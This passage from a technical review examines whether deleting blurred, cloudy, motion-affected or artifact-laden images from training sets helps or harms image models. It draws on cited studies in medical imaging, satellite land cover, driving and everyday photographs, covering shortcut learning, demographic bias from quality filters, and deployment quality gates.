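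$$(1-q)\,y + q\,(y+a) = y + qa$$

If one target in ten has a ghost image and the input doesn't show which, the network gets the lowest training error by adding a ghost at a tenth of its strength to every output. If the input does show the artifact, the network learns to reproduce it in full. This can happen in MRI reconstruction, where the input and the target come from the same scan. Adding more such pairs doesn't solve the problem, so a developer should delete them or find clean targets for them.

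In the breast MRI networks, by contrast, the artifacts that Brock and colleagues scored were in an input, and the target was a separate contrast-enhanced scan. A pair with a damaged input and a good target helps the network learn what to produce when the input is poor, so there is much less reason to delete it. Deleting such pairs brought almost no improvement in their experiment.

### Artifacts that give away the answer

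An artifact that hides nothing can still be a reason to delete an image if it acts as a shortcut. Dermatologists place rulers beside some skin lesions to measure them, and in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) found rulers somewhat more often in photographs of melanoma than in those of harmless lesions. The correlation with melanoma was 0.14 for rulers and 0.12 for dark corners, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

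To measure how much a network depended on such cues, the team built "trap sets". It chose training photographs in which the correlation between rulers and diagnosis rose to 0.35, and test photographs in which it reversed to −0.34, so a network that relied on rulers would get many test cases wrong. It did the same with other artifacts. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.58, not much better than guessing.

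G-AUDIT, a method published in 2026 for auditing medical datasets, checks for possible shortcuts before training. It measures how strongly an attribute is associated with the label and how easily a model could detect that attribute in the image. The risk is serious only when both are high. A ruler is easy to detect, but if it appears equally often beside melanomas and harmless moles, it is useless as a shortcut and is no reason to delete the photograph.

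Deleting every photograph with a ruler would remove the shortcut from training, but it can also remove many of the melanomas. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, of which 280 show melanoma and 200 contain rulers, and that 120 photographs have both. Deleting the 200 with rulers would remove 43% of the melanoma photographs. The network would also never learn to ignore rulers, so its response to one in use would be left to chance, as with the motion arcs in the simple bleeding model.

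A common reply to deletion is that a developer can break the link by rebalancing the data. Let $y$ be the diagnosis and $r$ the presence or absence of a ruler. One method gives each photograph a weight of

$$w(y, r) = \frac{P(y)\,P(r)}{P(y, r)}$$

where $P(y, r)$ is the share of photographs with that combination of diagnosis and ruler. Combinations that are rarer than they would be if diagnosis and rulers were unrelated count for more in training, and common ones count for less:

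| Photographs | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 120 | 0.47 | 56 |
| Harmless with ruler | 80 | 1.80 | 144 |
| Melanoma without ruler | 160 | 1.40 | 224 |
| Harmless without ruler | 640 | 0.90 | 576 |

Before weighting, 60% of the photographs with rulers show melanoma, compared with 20% of those without. After weighting, which keeps all 1,000 photographs in training, the figure is 28% in both groups, so a ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

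Bissoto and colleagues used a related method. They sorted the photographs into groups by diagnosis and by which of seven artifacts were present, then trained the network to reduce the error in its worst group instead of the average error over all photographs:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \text{average error}_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $g$ for a group. If the network relies on rulers, it does badly on harmless lesions with rulers, and training then focuses on that group. Training this way raised the AUC on the most extreme trap set from 0.58 to 0.68 without deleting any photographs.

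They also hid the artifacts at test time by replacing the skin around each lesion with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. This raised the ordinary network's score above 0.72, so the network had learned real signs of melanoma along with the shortcuts. The two methods together reached 0.74. Masking can hide a ruler beside the lesion, but not hair that lies across it.

Rebalancing also has limits. When artifacts were only weakly linked to diagnosis, training on the worst group gave slightly worse results on the team's own test photographs than ordinary training did, perhaps because the artifacts were still useful cues there. On other collections, it improved results only where the artifacts resembled those in training. The networks had apparently learned to ignore those particular artifacts without getting better at recognizing melanoma in general.

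Reweighting also needs examples that go against the pattern. If all 200 photographs with rulers showed melanoma, there would be no benign examples with rulers to give more weight to. The developer would have to collect some, mask the rulers, or delete the photographs. Deletion is a reasonable choice if the artifact belongs to an old camera or a single hospital and won't appear in use. If it will appear, the developer still needs photographs that show it with both diagnoses.

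## Does the same trade-off appear with satellite, road and everyday images?

The trade-off is easier to study with satellite and road images than with most medical scans, because researchers can reliably label even an unreadable image from a clear image of the same place. A satellite can pass over the same field again on a clear day, and a car can drive the same street again in sunshine. Doubtful labels are therefore a weaker reason to delete damaged images here.

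### Clouds over land

Land-cover models identify forests, fields and towns in satellite images, and developers usually train them on images taken under clear skies. For *BigEarthNet*, Sumbul, Charfuelan and colleagues (2019) assembled 590,326 small images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, using only large scenes with less than 1% cloud cover. They still found 70,987 images (12%) completely covered by snow, cloud or cloud shadow. They left these out of their training and test sets, and advised others who use only the Sentinel-2 images to do the same. The refined version, *reBEN* (2024), keeps such images but lists them in a separate file, so developers can decide whether to use them.

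In *CBEN*, Stricker, Iwamura and Kise (2026) report that clouds cover about 55% of the Earth's land at any time, so cloudy satellite images are normal in use. To test the drawbacks of training on clear images, they matched each BigEarthNet image with another of the same place, taken nine days apart on average, whose cloud cover was typical of that place and month. Clouds covered 65% of the new scenes on average. They reused the original labels because a forest or a town rarely changes in nine days.

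The team took three models that had already learned from cloud-free images by different methods, then trained one copy of each on the clear set and another on the cloudy set. Every model also received a radar image, and radar passes through cloud. The scores are average precision, on which 100 is perfect:

| Earlier training method | Clear-trained, clear test | Cloudy-trained, clear test | Clear-trained, cloudy test | Cloudy-trained, cloudy test |
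|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 79.6 | 75.3 | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 60.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 54.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | 73.7 | 69.7 | 40.4 | 69.1 |

Training on clear images raised scores by 4 to 6 points on clear images and lowered them by 17 to 29 points on cloudy ones. By the break-even formula, it would improve overall performance only if fewer than about 12% to 26% of the images in use resembled the cloudy set. This range is rough because average precision isn't a simple average over images, but most of the world is cloudier than that.

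The cloudy-trained models scored nearly as well on cloudy images as on clear ones, so the radar and the visible ground together contained enough information for the task. Lost information therefore can't explain most of the clear-trained models' failure. Those models received the same radar images, but their training had never required relying on them.

The masked autoencoder trained on clear images lost the most performance. This is surprising because the model had learned by filling in hidden patches of images, which seems like good practice for handling clouds. Stricker and colleagues suggest that scattered hidden patches are too unlike a cloud, which can cover a whole region.

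The cloudy images replaced the clear ones in training, and the team did not test a mixture. Adding cloudy images to a clear set would probably cause a smaller loss on clear images than the 4 to 6 points reported.

Mobsite, Hostache and colleagues (2025), in *Not every day is a sunny day*, ran a similar comparison that included models without radar. They pasted real cloud from a Brazilian scene onto clear images, hiding up to 70% of each. Two networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3, then outlined seven types of land cover. The scores measure overlap with the reference outlines (shared area divided by combined area), averaged over the types and multiplied by 100:

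| Network and input | Clear-trained, clear test | Cloud-trained, clear test | Clear-trained, cloudy test | Cloud-trained, cloudy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, optical only | 47.8 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 28.4 |
| DeepLabV3, optical only | 39.2 | 45.6 | 15.8 | 43.5 |
| U-Net, optical and radar | 51.6 | 51.3 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| DeepLabV3, optical and radar | 43.2 | 45.7 | 14.2 | 45.7 |

With radar alone, U-Net scored 38.9 and DeepLabV3 36.9. So on cloudy images, the networks trained on clear images did much worse with radar and optical images together than they would have with radar alone. Including cloudy images in training fixed this problem.

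The effect on clear images varied widely. For U-Net without radar, training with clouds lowered the score on clear images by 12 points and raised it on cloudy ones by 13, so leaving clouds out would give better results overall if fewer than about half the images in use were cloudy. DeepLabV3 improved on both kinds. Both networks trained on the same images, so the clouds alone can't explain U-Net's loss. Chance in training may have contributed, since only one result was reported for each setting. The test was also easy in one respect for the networks trained with clouds, because the clouds in the training and test images came from the same Brazilian scene.

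Deleting damaged images does less harm when other images show the same place. Crop maps, for example, often use a whole season of images of each field, so a cloud filter removes some views of a field but leaves others. *Convolutional LSTMs for Cloud-Robust Segmentation of Remote Sensing Imagery* (2018) compared five versions of such a series, from all 46 images down to the four cloud-free ones. Accuracy was similar across all five, though slightly lower for the full series and the four cloud-free images. The four images may have done worse because they miss some stages of plant growth. *Self-attention for raw optical Satellite Time Series Classification* (2019) found that some networks learn to give cloudy dates little weight, which makes deleting them less necessary.

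Much other work on satellite models measures how much performance drops on damaged images, but not how much filtering the training data contributes to that drop. *REOBench* (2025), for example, applied twelve kinds of corruption to images and found performance losses from under 1% to over 20%.

### Driving at night and in bad weather

As with the experts' endoscopy images, bad weather is often missing from driving datasets because nobody collected or labeled much of it, not because anyone deleted it. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) examined the 10,000 images with pixel-by-pixel labels in BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Only 1,346 showed fog, rain, snow or night, and their labels were unreliable.

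The team's own dataset, ACDC, has 4,006 images from Swiss roads, divided almost equally among the four conditions. For each image, the team also recorded the same scene on a clear day. Annotators first labeled what they could identify in the bad image, then used the clear one and the original video to fill in much of the rest. This took 3.3 hours per image on average, but it provided labels for parts of the road that nobody could identify from the bad image alone.

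The team then trained a network called HRNet with and without these images. Cityscapes is a standard collection of clear daytime street scenes, and the scores use the same overlap measure as the cloud experiment:

| Training images | Score on Cityscapes | Score on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 80.4 | 35.3 |
| Cityscapes and ACDC | 81.2 | 74.8 |

Adding the bad-weather images more than doubled the score on ACDC without lowering the score on clear scenes. But the added images also made the training set larger and came from the same camera and roads as the test images, which must account for some of the 39.5-point gain.

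A second experiment helps separate the two effects. Sakaridis and colleagues trained another network, DeepLabv3+, on the 400 training images of a single ACDC condition and tested it on all four:

| Test condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on a different ACDC condition | Trained on the same condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 58.5 to 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Night | 25.0 | 38.0 to 46.0 | 59.2 |
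| Rain | 50.0 | 55.6 to 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 49.6 to 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on daytime images of fog, rain or snow raised the night score by 13 to 21 points compared with training on Cityscapes. Familiar roads and a familiar camera probably explain much of that gain, along with some general tolerance of poor visibility. Training on night images added another 13 to 21 points. The last two columns compare training sets of equal size from the same project, so the difference between them, which ranges from 3.5 to 21 points, is the better estimate of what a developer loses by leaving out one condition.

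Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled for night, because the team mounted the camera in front of the windshield at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The team also kept only footage where the bad conditions were intense, so ordinary drizzle would probably have a smaller effect.

More recently, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) confirmed the fall in accuracy in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, but did not test its cause. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The detectors scored at most 3% lower in fog than on clear BDD100K images, 16% to 24% lower in snow, 19% to 35% lower in rain and 50% to 63% lower at night.

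The camera and the roads changed along with the weather, so Mahin and colleagues' design doesn't isolate the loss due to conditions, although they say it does. They also didn't run the same test on a detector trained on bad weather, so the result doesn't measure how much including such images would have helped. The night figure depends heavily on rare objects because it gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. The loss at night was 73% to 91% for trucks and 22% to 34% for cars.

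The three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated even at night, meaning that their confidence scores matched how often their detections were right. That is reassuring after the overconfident medical models described earlier, but the measure covers only detections, so it leaves out any pedestrian a detector missed.

Developers can also generate images of the missing weather. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image-editing model to turn ordinary driving images into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, then removed the ones containing hallucinations. A detector trained with the rest improved slightly on real images of bad weather. The gain for pedestrians at night and in rain was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

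There is less direct evidence about dirt on the lens. Kaur and colleagues included it in their traffic-sign experiments, but they tested on a filtered set, so their results can't show how much filtering the training data hurts performance on damaged images.

### Everyday photographs

Deleting poor images looks better in *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (Chen and Chung, 2025). The study used the AI-generated half of CIFAKE, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. A small network trained on 45,000 undamaged pictures classified 88.5% of the test pictures correctly. Chen and Chung then damaged the training pictures in various ways and retrained the network each time.

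In tests where every training picture was damaged, blur and severe shrinking did the most harm among common faults. Averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a 5-by-5 square cut accuracy to 54.7%, and shrinking the pictures to 4 by 4 pixels cut it to 32.1%. Accuracy stayed above 82% when the brightness was halved or doubled. The faults weren't matched in strength, so this isn't a general ranking.

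A developer deciding what to delete has a different problem, since only some of the images are bad. Chen and Chung also damaged smaller shares of the training set, and one of their other tests provides a useful comparison. They discarded half the pictures and filled the gap with copies of the remaining half, which is close to deleting half the data and training for just as long:

| What happened to half of the training pictures | Accuracy on undamaged test pictures |
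|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% |
| Replaced with copies of the other half | 84.5% |
| Blurred mildly | 84.1% |
| Blurred more strongly | 82.4% |
| Shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and enlarged again | 81.8% |
| Made three times as bright | 78.4% |
| Reduced to a thumbnail on a black background | 75.3% |

Most of the loss from mild blur therefore seems to come from having fewer good pictures, which deleting the blurred ones wouldn't replace. Deleting them would have raised accuracy by about 0.4 points, well within the noise, since raising the blurred share from 24% to 25% changed accuracy by 1.6 points. Deleting the thumbnails would have raised it by about 9 points, but CleanVision, a free tool for finding bad images, flagged none of them at its default cut-off.

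All of these tests used undamaged pictures, so they measure only what deletion gains on clean images, not what it loses on damaged ones.

An older experiment did test both kinds. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, trained three networks on 500 small photographs, either clean or altered with noise, rotation or a combination. They tested each network on one clean set and 68 altered ones. These are the results of training on clean photographs and on photographs with two kinds of noise, Gaussian followed by salt-and-pepper:

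| Network | Clean-trained, average | Noise-trained, average | Clean-trained, worst set | Noise-trained, worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.3% | 89.8% | 83.2% | 87.6% |
| VGG-19 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 88.6% | 82.2% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

Noise training made all three networks more consistent across the test sets. AlexNet and VGG-19 lost 1 to 2 points on clean photographs, but ResNet50 got worse on every test set. Its best score after noise training was lower than its worst score after clean training, so the extra consistency was no benefit. In another version of the paper, Dai and Berleant write that training with two alterations improves accuracy as well as robustness, which isn't true of ResNet50.

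ResNet50 may simply have failed to learn. After training on any of the four sets altered only with noise, it scored between 81.6% and 82.9% on every test set. Suppose the reported accuracy is an average over ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows a cat. Random guessing among ten classes would then score

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$$

This is an inference from the numbers, but it would also explain how AlexNet reached 92% on clean photographs after training on only 500 of them. If it is right, the ResNet50 result is evidence of a failed training run rather than a general drawback of keeping noisy images.

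Filtering is most extensive for models trained on captioned pictures from the web. *No Filter* (2024) found that keeping only pictures with English captions can harm performance on under-represented regions. That filter selects by language, so the result doesn't measure the effect of deleting blurred or badly lit pictures, but it is a reason to check whether a quality filter also removes more pictures from some regions than others.

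## Which patients, places and usable images disappear with the filter?

Filtering images by quality alone removes a larger share of images from some kinds of patients and some hospitals than from others, because quality depends partly on who is in the image and who took it. People who are in pain, confused, trembling or very young find it harder to lie still. Metal implants cause streaks on CT however carefully the staff work. Older scanners and hurried clinics produce poorer images of everyone.

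### How a 10% filter can remove 30% of a group

Let $W$ be a trait of the patient and $K$ the event that the filter keeps the image. The share of patients with the trait after filtering is

$$P(W \mid K) = P(W) \times \frac{P(K \mid W)}{P(K)}$$

The share stays the same only if the filter keeps these patients' images at the same rate as everyone else's. In an invented collection of 1,000 brain scans, 100 come from patients with a tremor:

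| Patients | Scans before | Scans removed | Scans left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe tremor | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Mild tremor | 60 | 6 (10%) | 54 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| No tremor | 900 | 70 (8%) | 830 | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 900 | 100% | 100% |

The filter removes 10% of all scans but 30% of those from patients with a tremor. The share of scans from these patients falls only from 10% to 7.8% of the collection, but the share from patients with a severe tremor falls by more than half.

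If the developer has recorded who has a tremor, they can count each remaining severe case 2.5 times in training. This restores the original mix of patients but not of images. The 16 remaining scans are the ones in which these patients managed to hold still, so the model still isn't trained on the scans they usually produce.

### Who drops out of brain studies

The most detailed measurements of whom a quality rule removes come from functional MRI research, which aims to study the brain, not to train diagnostic models. The scanner images the whole brain about every second for several minutes, and researchers measure how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together. Head movements of less than a millimeter can distort the result, so researchers exclude many people.

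The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study is following 11,836 American children from the age of nine or ten. Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, compared eight ways of choosing which of the children's scans to use. ABCD's own recommendation requires at least five minutes of images in which the head moved no more than 0.2 mm from one image to the next. It excluded 19% of the children overall, but 39% of the 382 boys with low cognitive scores and 28% of the 552 non-white children with high scores for psychiatric symptoms.

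An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of exclusion are twice as high. These are the ratios under the study's recommended rule, first for each trait alone and then after adjusting for the other traits:

| Trait | Trait alone | Adjusted for other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Family income under $25,000 (compared with $100,000 to $200,000) | 1.98 | 1.17, not significant |
| Black (compared with white) | 1.79 | 1.20, not significant |
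| Male (compared with female) | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Higher body mass index, per standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| More psychiatric symptoms, per standard deviation | 1.20 | 1.16 |

The adjusted figures suggest that low income predicts exclusion mainly because it goes along with other traits. Still, the filtered data contain too few children from poor families.

Peverill and colleagues found that the kept and excluded children differed even before any motion limit applied. The differences grew as the limit tightened to about 0.2 mm and then shrank, though the researchers had expected stricter limits to increase them. The strictest limit, 0.1 mm, excluded 56% of the children, so it must have excluded many who were not especially restless. A lenient filter can therefore distort the mix of patients almost as much as a strict one, or more.

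Autism research has the same problem with a trait that is itself the subject of study. Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, applied two common motion rules to children aged 8 to 13. The lenient one tolerated movements of up to 3 mm between images, and the strict one allowed an average of only 0.2 mm. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

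| Motion rule | Autistic children excluded | Typically developing children excluded | Autistic share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 137 | 0 of 348 | 28% |
| Lenient | 39 (28.5%) | 56 (16.1%) | 25% |
| Strict | 111 (81.0%) | 209 (60.1%) | 16% |

The autistic children who remained after filtering tended to be older, with milder social difficulties, better motor control and higher intellectual ability. Every child had practiced in a mock scanner, and the original studies had left out children with an intellectual disability, so a hospital's patients would probably include more who can't keep still.

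Nebel and colleagues treated the excluded scans as missing data. They estimated each child's chance of producing a usable scan from traits such as age and symptoms, then gave more weight to usable scans from children who had been unlikely to produce one. They combined this weighting with predictions of what the missing scans would have shown. The corrected analysis found more differences between the two groups of children than the ordinary one, though nobody knows the true number. The method needs some usable scans from every kind of child. The strict exclusion rule left too few, so the team corrected only the sample from the lenient rule.

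Motion rules can remove even more adults. *The State of Motion*, by Sadil, Ansari and colleagues, examined six datasets with more than 50,000 people, from children to the elderly. Commonly used strict limits would exclude over 80% of participants from one set of scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The youngest and oldest people, those with a higher body mass index and those with conditions that cause movement would be excluded most often.

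Image-reading models more often use structural scans, which show anatomy. *Systematic comparisons of different quality control approaches* (Nakua, Hawco and colleagues, 2023) tested four ways of filtering such scans in three collections of children's data. The excluded children were younger and tended to have lower IQ and more difficulty in everyday life, although the details varied by collection. The four methods excluded different children but had similar effects on the overall mix, so changing the method may not solve the problem.

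Some filtered samples look reasonably balanced. *Neural and cognitive correlates of adolescent anxiety* kept 3,499 ABCD participants at a later visit, when they were about 12, and found them broadly similar to the children it excluded. Hispanic children made up about 22% of those included and 19% of those excluded. Older children move less, which may have helped. But comparing one trait at a time can miss heavy losses among children who share a combination of traits, such as boys with low cognitive scores.

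Dementia is a clear concern because confused patients may not understand or remember an instruction to keep still. As recently as 2023, Bottani, Burgos and colleagues wrote in *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* that classifiers had achieved high accuracy on research datasets but that nobody had evaluated them on routine clinical scans. They used such scans from the data warehouse of the Greater Paris hospitals. A hospital archive like this includes patients a research study might never recruit and scans the study might delete.

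### When the filter removes a place

Some of the apparent differences in which patients are excluded come from differences between hospitals. The ABCD study has 21 sites, and researchers can get its scans from two processing pipelines. In one, Peverill and colleagues found that up to 76% of the children at some sites were missing before any motion limit was applied. In ABCD's own pipeline, the highest figure was 32%. Several of the sites with heavy losses had more children from ethnic minorities. Once the analysis accounted for site, exclusion was no longer clearly linked to neighborhood disadvantage or race, except for Asian children.

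So two children with the same habits and health could have very different chances of staying in the data, depending on where they lived. Image quality was also tied to location in the glioblastoma data, where nearly all the poor images came from one hospital. Equipment may contribute too. Nebel and colleagues note that 15 of the 21 ABCD sites tracked head motion during the scan to ensure they collected enough still images, which gives a restless child at those sites a better chance of passing the filter.

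The two pipelines also differed in which children they excluded. The first dropped 2,276 children before applying a motion limit, but 1,802 of them were in the study's own tabulated data. The tabulated data had a looser entry rule, so these children's scans weren't necessarily good, but exclusion clearly depended on the pipeline as well as the child.

### Usable images that the filter rejects

Filters also delete images that an expert could use. To see how often, Parreño Centeno and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a small crop from a microscope slide if artifacts covered no more than 1% of it and tissue covered at least half. They showed a pathologist 100 crops without revealing the filter's results. The pathologist called 43 usable and 45 unusable, and was uncertain about 12.

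When the team applied this rule to hand-outlined areas, the rule rejected 22 of the 43 usable crops and kept only one of the 45 unusable ones. With a program's estimates of the same areas, it rejected 18 usable crops and kept five unusable ones. Both versions agreed with the pathologist in 74% of the clear cases, so better outlines changed the kind of mistake but not the number of mistakes.

The pathologist's assessment matched the hand-drawn outlines on whether an artifact was present in all 100 crops, but not on whether it mattered. In the 41 crops where artifacts covered between 5% and 10% of the area, the pathologist called 21 usable. Raising the limit to 10% would have kept those 21, but also at least eight unusable crops. Area is a poor guide to usability in this range, perhaps because an artifact's position matters more. A fold across a tumor does more harm than one of the same size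 in the surrounding tissue.

The team chose many crops with large artifacts and none with artifacts covering less than about 5%, so these error rates don't describe ordinary slides. The rates also depend on one pathologist's judgment.

A filter can misclassify a whole type of tissue as an empty image. Parreño Centeno and colleagues describe a tissue detector that relied on color saturation and left out areas containing fat and the air sacs of the lung. Developers used the remaining areas to train a second program to find artifacts, and it flagged normal tissue as damaged, partly because of the first filter's mistake. If someone used the second program to clean a training set, it could remove more of the same tissue.

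Motion measurements have a similar flaw, because breathing slightly changes the magnetic field in the scanner, which can make a still head appear to move. Sadil and colleagues found that this inflated adults' motion estimates, and that removing the breathing frequencies from the estimates meaningfully reduced exclusions. The usual motion limits therefore exclude some people whose apparent movement came mostly from breathing.

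### What raters count as poor

Human ratings depend on what raters expect an image to be good for. In *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, a scan taken with thick slices under the hospital's usual protocol, with the patient still, could get the same low grade as one with motion.

Sometimes the rating applies to the output of other software. *Multimethod investigation of the neurobiological basis of ADHD symptomatology in children* describes how ABCD technicians check a computer's reconstruction of the brain's surface for five problems and recommend exclusion if they rate any one of them "severe". Two of the five are errors in where the software drew the boundaries of brain tissue. These errors matter to a researcher measuring the brain's surface, but a network that reads the original scan may not need those boundaries.

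Quality control can also exclude children for reasons other than the quality of the image being analyzed. In *Adverse childhood experiences and fronto-subcortical structures in the developing brain*, it removed 132 of 956 structural scans, 96 because of motion and nine because of anomalies in the child's brain rather than faults in the image. The team also dropped 123 children from its analysis of diffusion scans because their structural scans had failed. It did not check the diffusion scans first, although a child who moved during one scan may have kept still for the other.

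*The impact of quality control on cortical morphometry comparisons in autism* notes that one common automated score for brain scans has no widely accepted threshold, and leaves the choice of method to each researcher.

### When keeping the images does not help the group

Keeping a group's damaged images helps that group only if the labels are accurate enough. Suppose 12 of the 30 deleted tremor scans show a small bleed, but motion hid half the bleeds from the radiologist who labeled them. Keeping all 30 scans would add six correct examples of bleeding and six bleeds labeled "healthy". The model would learn to miss bleeding in the patients the developer was trying to include.

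Labels that software calculates from the image are especially risky. In nearly all of Nakua and colleagues' comparisons, the estimated thickness of the brain's outer layer was lower in the excluded children. Some may really have had thinner outer layers, but poor scans also distort these measurements. A model trained on the estimates could learn to predict a thinner outer layer in restless children.

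Even correct labels can mislead a classifier if they correlate with image damage. Doctors diagnose autism from behavior, so motion in the scanner doesn't make the diagnosis less reliable. But motion makes nearby brain regions look more strongly connected and distant ones less so, the pattern one theory of autism predicts. Nebel and colleagues point out that studies with stricter motion control have found largely typical connections. A classifier trained on the unfiltered scans could rely on motion and mistake restless children for autistic ones.

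This problem extends beyond autism. *A motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* tested 45 traits in 7,270 ABCD children after standard cleaning but without removing the images in which the children moved. Motion significantly affected the apparent link between brain connections and 19 of the traits. The HBCD Study's *Functional MRI* documentation reports that including lower-quality scans did not substantially change average connections. The two findings are compatible because motion can leave an average nearly unchanged and still distort comparisons between children who move a lot and those who don't.

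The choice of limit can ease this conflict between clean data and a representative sample. In Peverill and colleagues' comparison, limits of 0.2 mm and 0.4 mm left the least sign of motion in the measured connections, while 0.5 mm left more. The kept and excluded children differed most at a limit close to 0.2 mm. The 0.4 mm limit gave similarly clean results and excluded fewer children. However, 0.3 mm did worse than either, so the measure is too erratic to identify one best limit.

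## Can a quality check at deployment make up for the gap?

The strongest defense of training a model only on clean images is that the developer can also refuse to run it on damaged ones. If a quality gate rejects every image of the kind the developer removed from training, the model never receives an image unlike those it trained on, and its score on a clean test set correctly describes its performance in use. But some patients then get no answer instead of a wrong one, and whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to them next.

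### How a gate works

A quality gate scores each image before the diagnostic model runs, using the same kinds of measurement as a training filter, and compares the score with a threshold. One of the best-documented gates belongs to IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. In 2018 it became the first AI system that US regulators authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors for focus, color balance, exposure and whether the four photographs show the right parts of the retina. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.

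The right threshold depends on what a refusal costs. Suppose an image with quality score $q$ has a chance $e(q)$ of getting a wrong answer, a wrong answer does harm $H$, and a refusal costs $C$. Refusing is better when

$$e(q) > \frac{C}{H}$$

If rejecting an image means a 30-second retake, and that is a hundredth as bad as an error, the check should reject any image with more than a 1% chance of error. If it means a day's trip to a hospital, and that is a fifth as bad as an error, the check should reject only images with more than a 20% chance of error. Two clinics with the same model may therefore need different thresholds. Even with a perfect check, filtering damaged images out of the training data can lead to more rejections, because a model that makes more errors on damaged images can accept fewer of them.

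The gate also has to match the training filter. Suppose the filter deleted every image with a quality score below 7, but the gate rejects only those below 5. Images scoring 5 or 6 will reach a model that wasn't trained on any images with those scores. If the gate is stricter than the filter, it rejects images the model could have handled. Using the same cutoff for both isn't enough if they measure different things. For example, a gate that checks focus won't stop a scan with metal streaks.

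A quality check matched to the training filter can reject many images. With the usual cut-off, it would reject 14.5% of Koyama and colleagues' eye scans. In the glioblastoma study, it would reject nearly all of Gothenburg's scans, making the model almost useless there.

### What happens to the people it refuses

In an invented example, 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have the disease. The quality check rejects 20% of the images, regardless of disease, which excludes 20 people with the disease and 180 without it. The model's sensitivity on the accepted images is 90%, so it detects 72 of the remaining 80 people with the disease.

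| Follow-up of refused people | Diseased people found, of 100 | Healthy people referred because of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0 |
| All referred and examined | 92 | 180 |

The developer can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% in both cases. The share of all diseased people found is

$$S = (1-r)\,s + r\,f$$

where $r$ is the share of diseased people whose images the gate refuses, $s$ is the sensitivity on accepted images, and $f$ is the share of the refused diseased people whose disease someone finds later. With no follow-up $f$ is 0, and in the second row it is 1.

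Refusal is unrelated to disease in this example, so the 200 refused people have the same 10% rate of disease as everyone who came. Referring them all sends specialists an unscreened group.

In practice, $f$ is often well below 1. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a trial in Rwanda that referred people after AI eye screening. Only 51.5% of those who got the AI's result immediately attended, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human reading. If 51.5% of the 20 people with disease whom the check refused attended, about 82 cases would be found in total. Attendance might be lower among people told only that their photograph was unreadable.

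Without follow-up for people whose images are refused, the quality check leads to fewer detected cases than using the model alone. A model that detected only 40% of disease in the poor images would find 8 people with disease in addition to the 72. It would also give the other 12 a false all-clear, whereas people whose images are refused can at least learn that they have no result.

### A gate in Thai clinics

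Google tested the combination of clean training data and a strict quality check at 11 clinics in Thailand. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, reports that the retinopathy model had trained on high-quality scans and was designed to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

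Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses, especially when they thought the rejected images showed no disease. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the images.

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, 200 retinal specialists and a goal of screening 60% of the patients, or 2.7 million people, each year. If a quality check rejected the images of a fifth of them and clinics referred all of those patients to specialists, each specialist would have 2,700 extra patients a year.

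*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with limited resources can produce. According to Google's account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team eventually replaced automatic referral with a review by eye specialists, who examined ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey but used specialists' time. Beede also argues that AI systems need training to handle variations such as poor lighting, which would reduce the need for refusals.

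In a later study at nine Thai primary care sites, the AI detected 91.4% of vision-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image as a safeguard (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed referral for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so that figure doesn't show how often the quality check rejected an image. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph.

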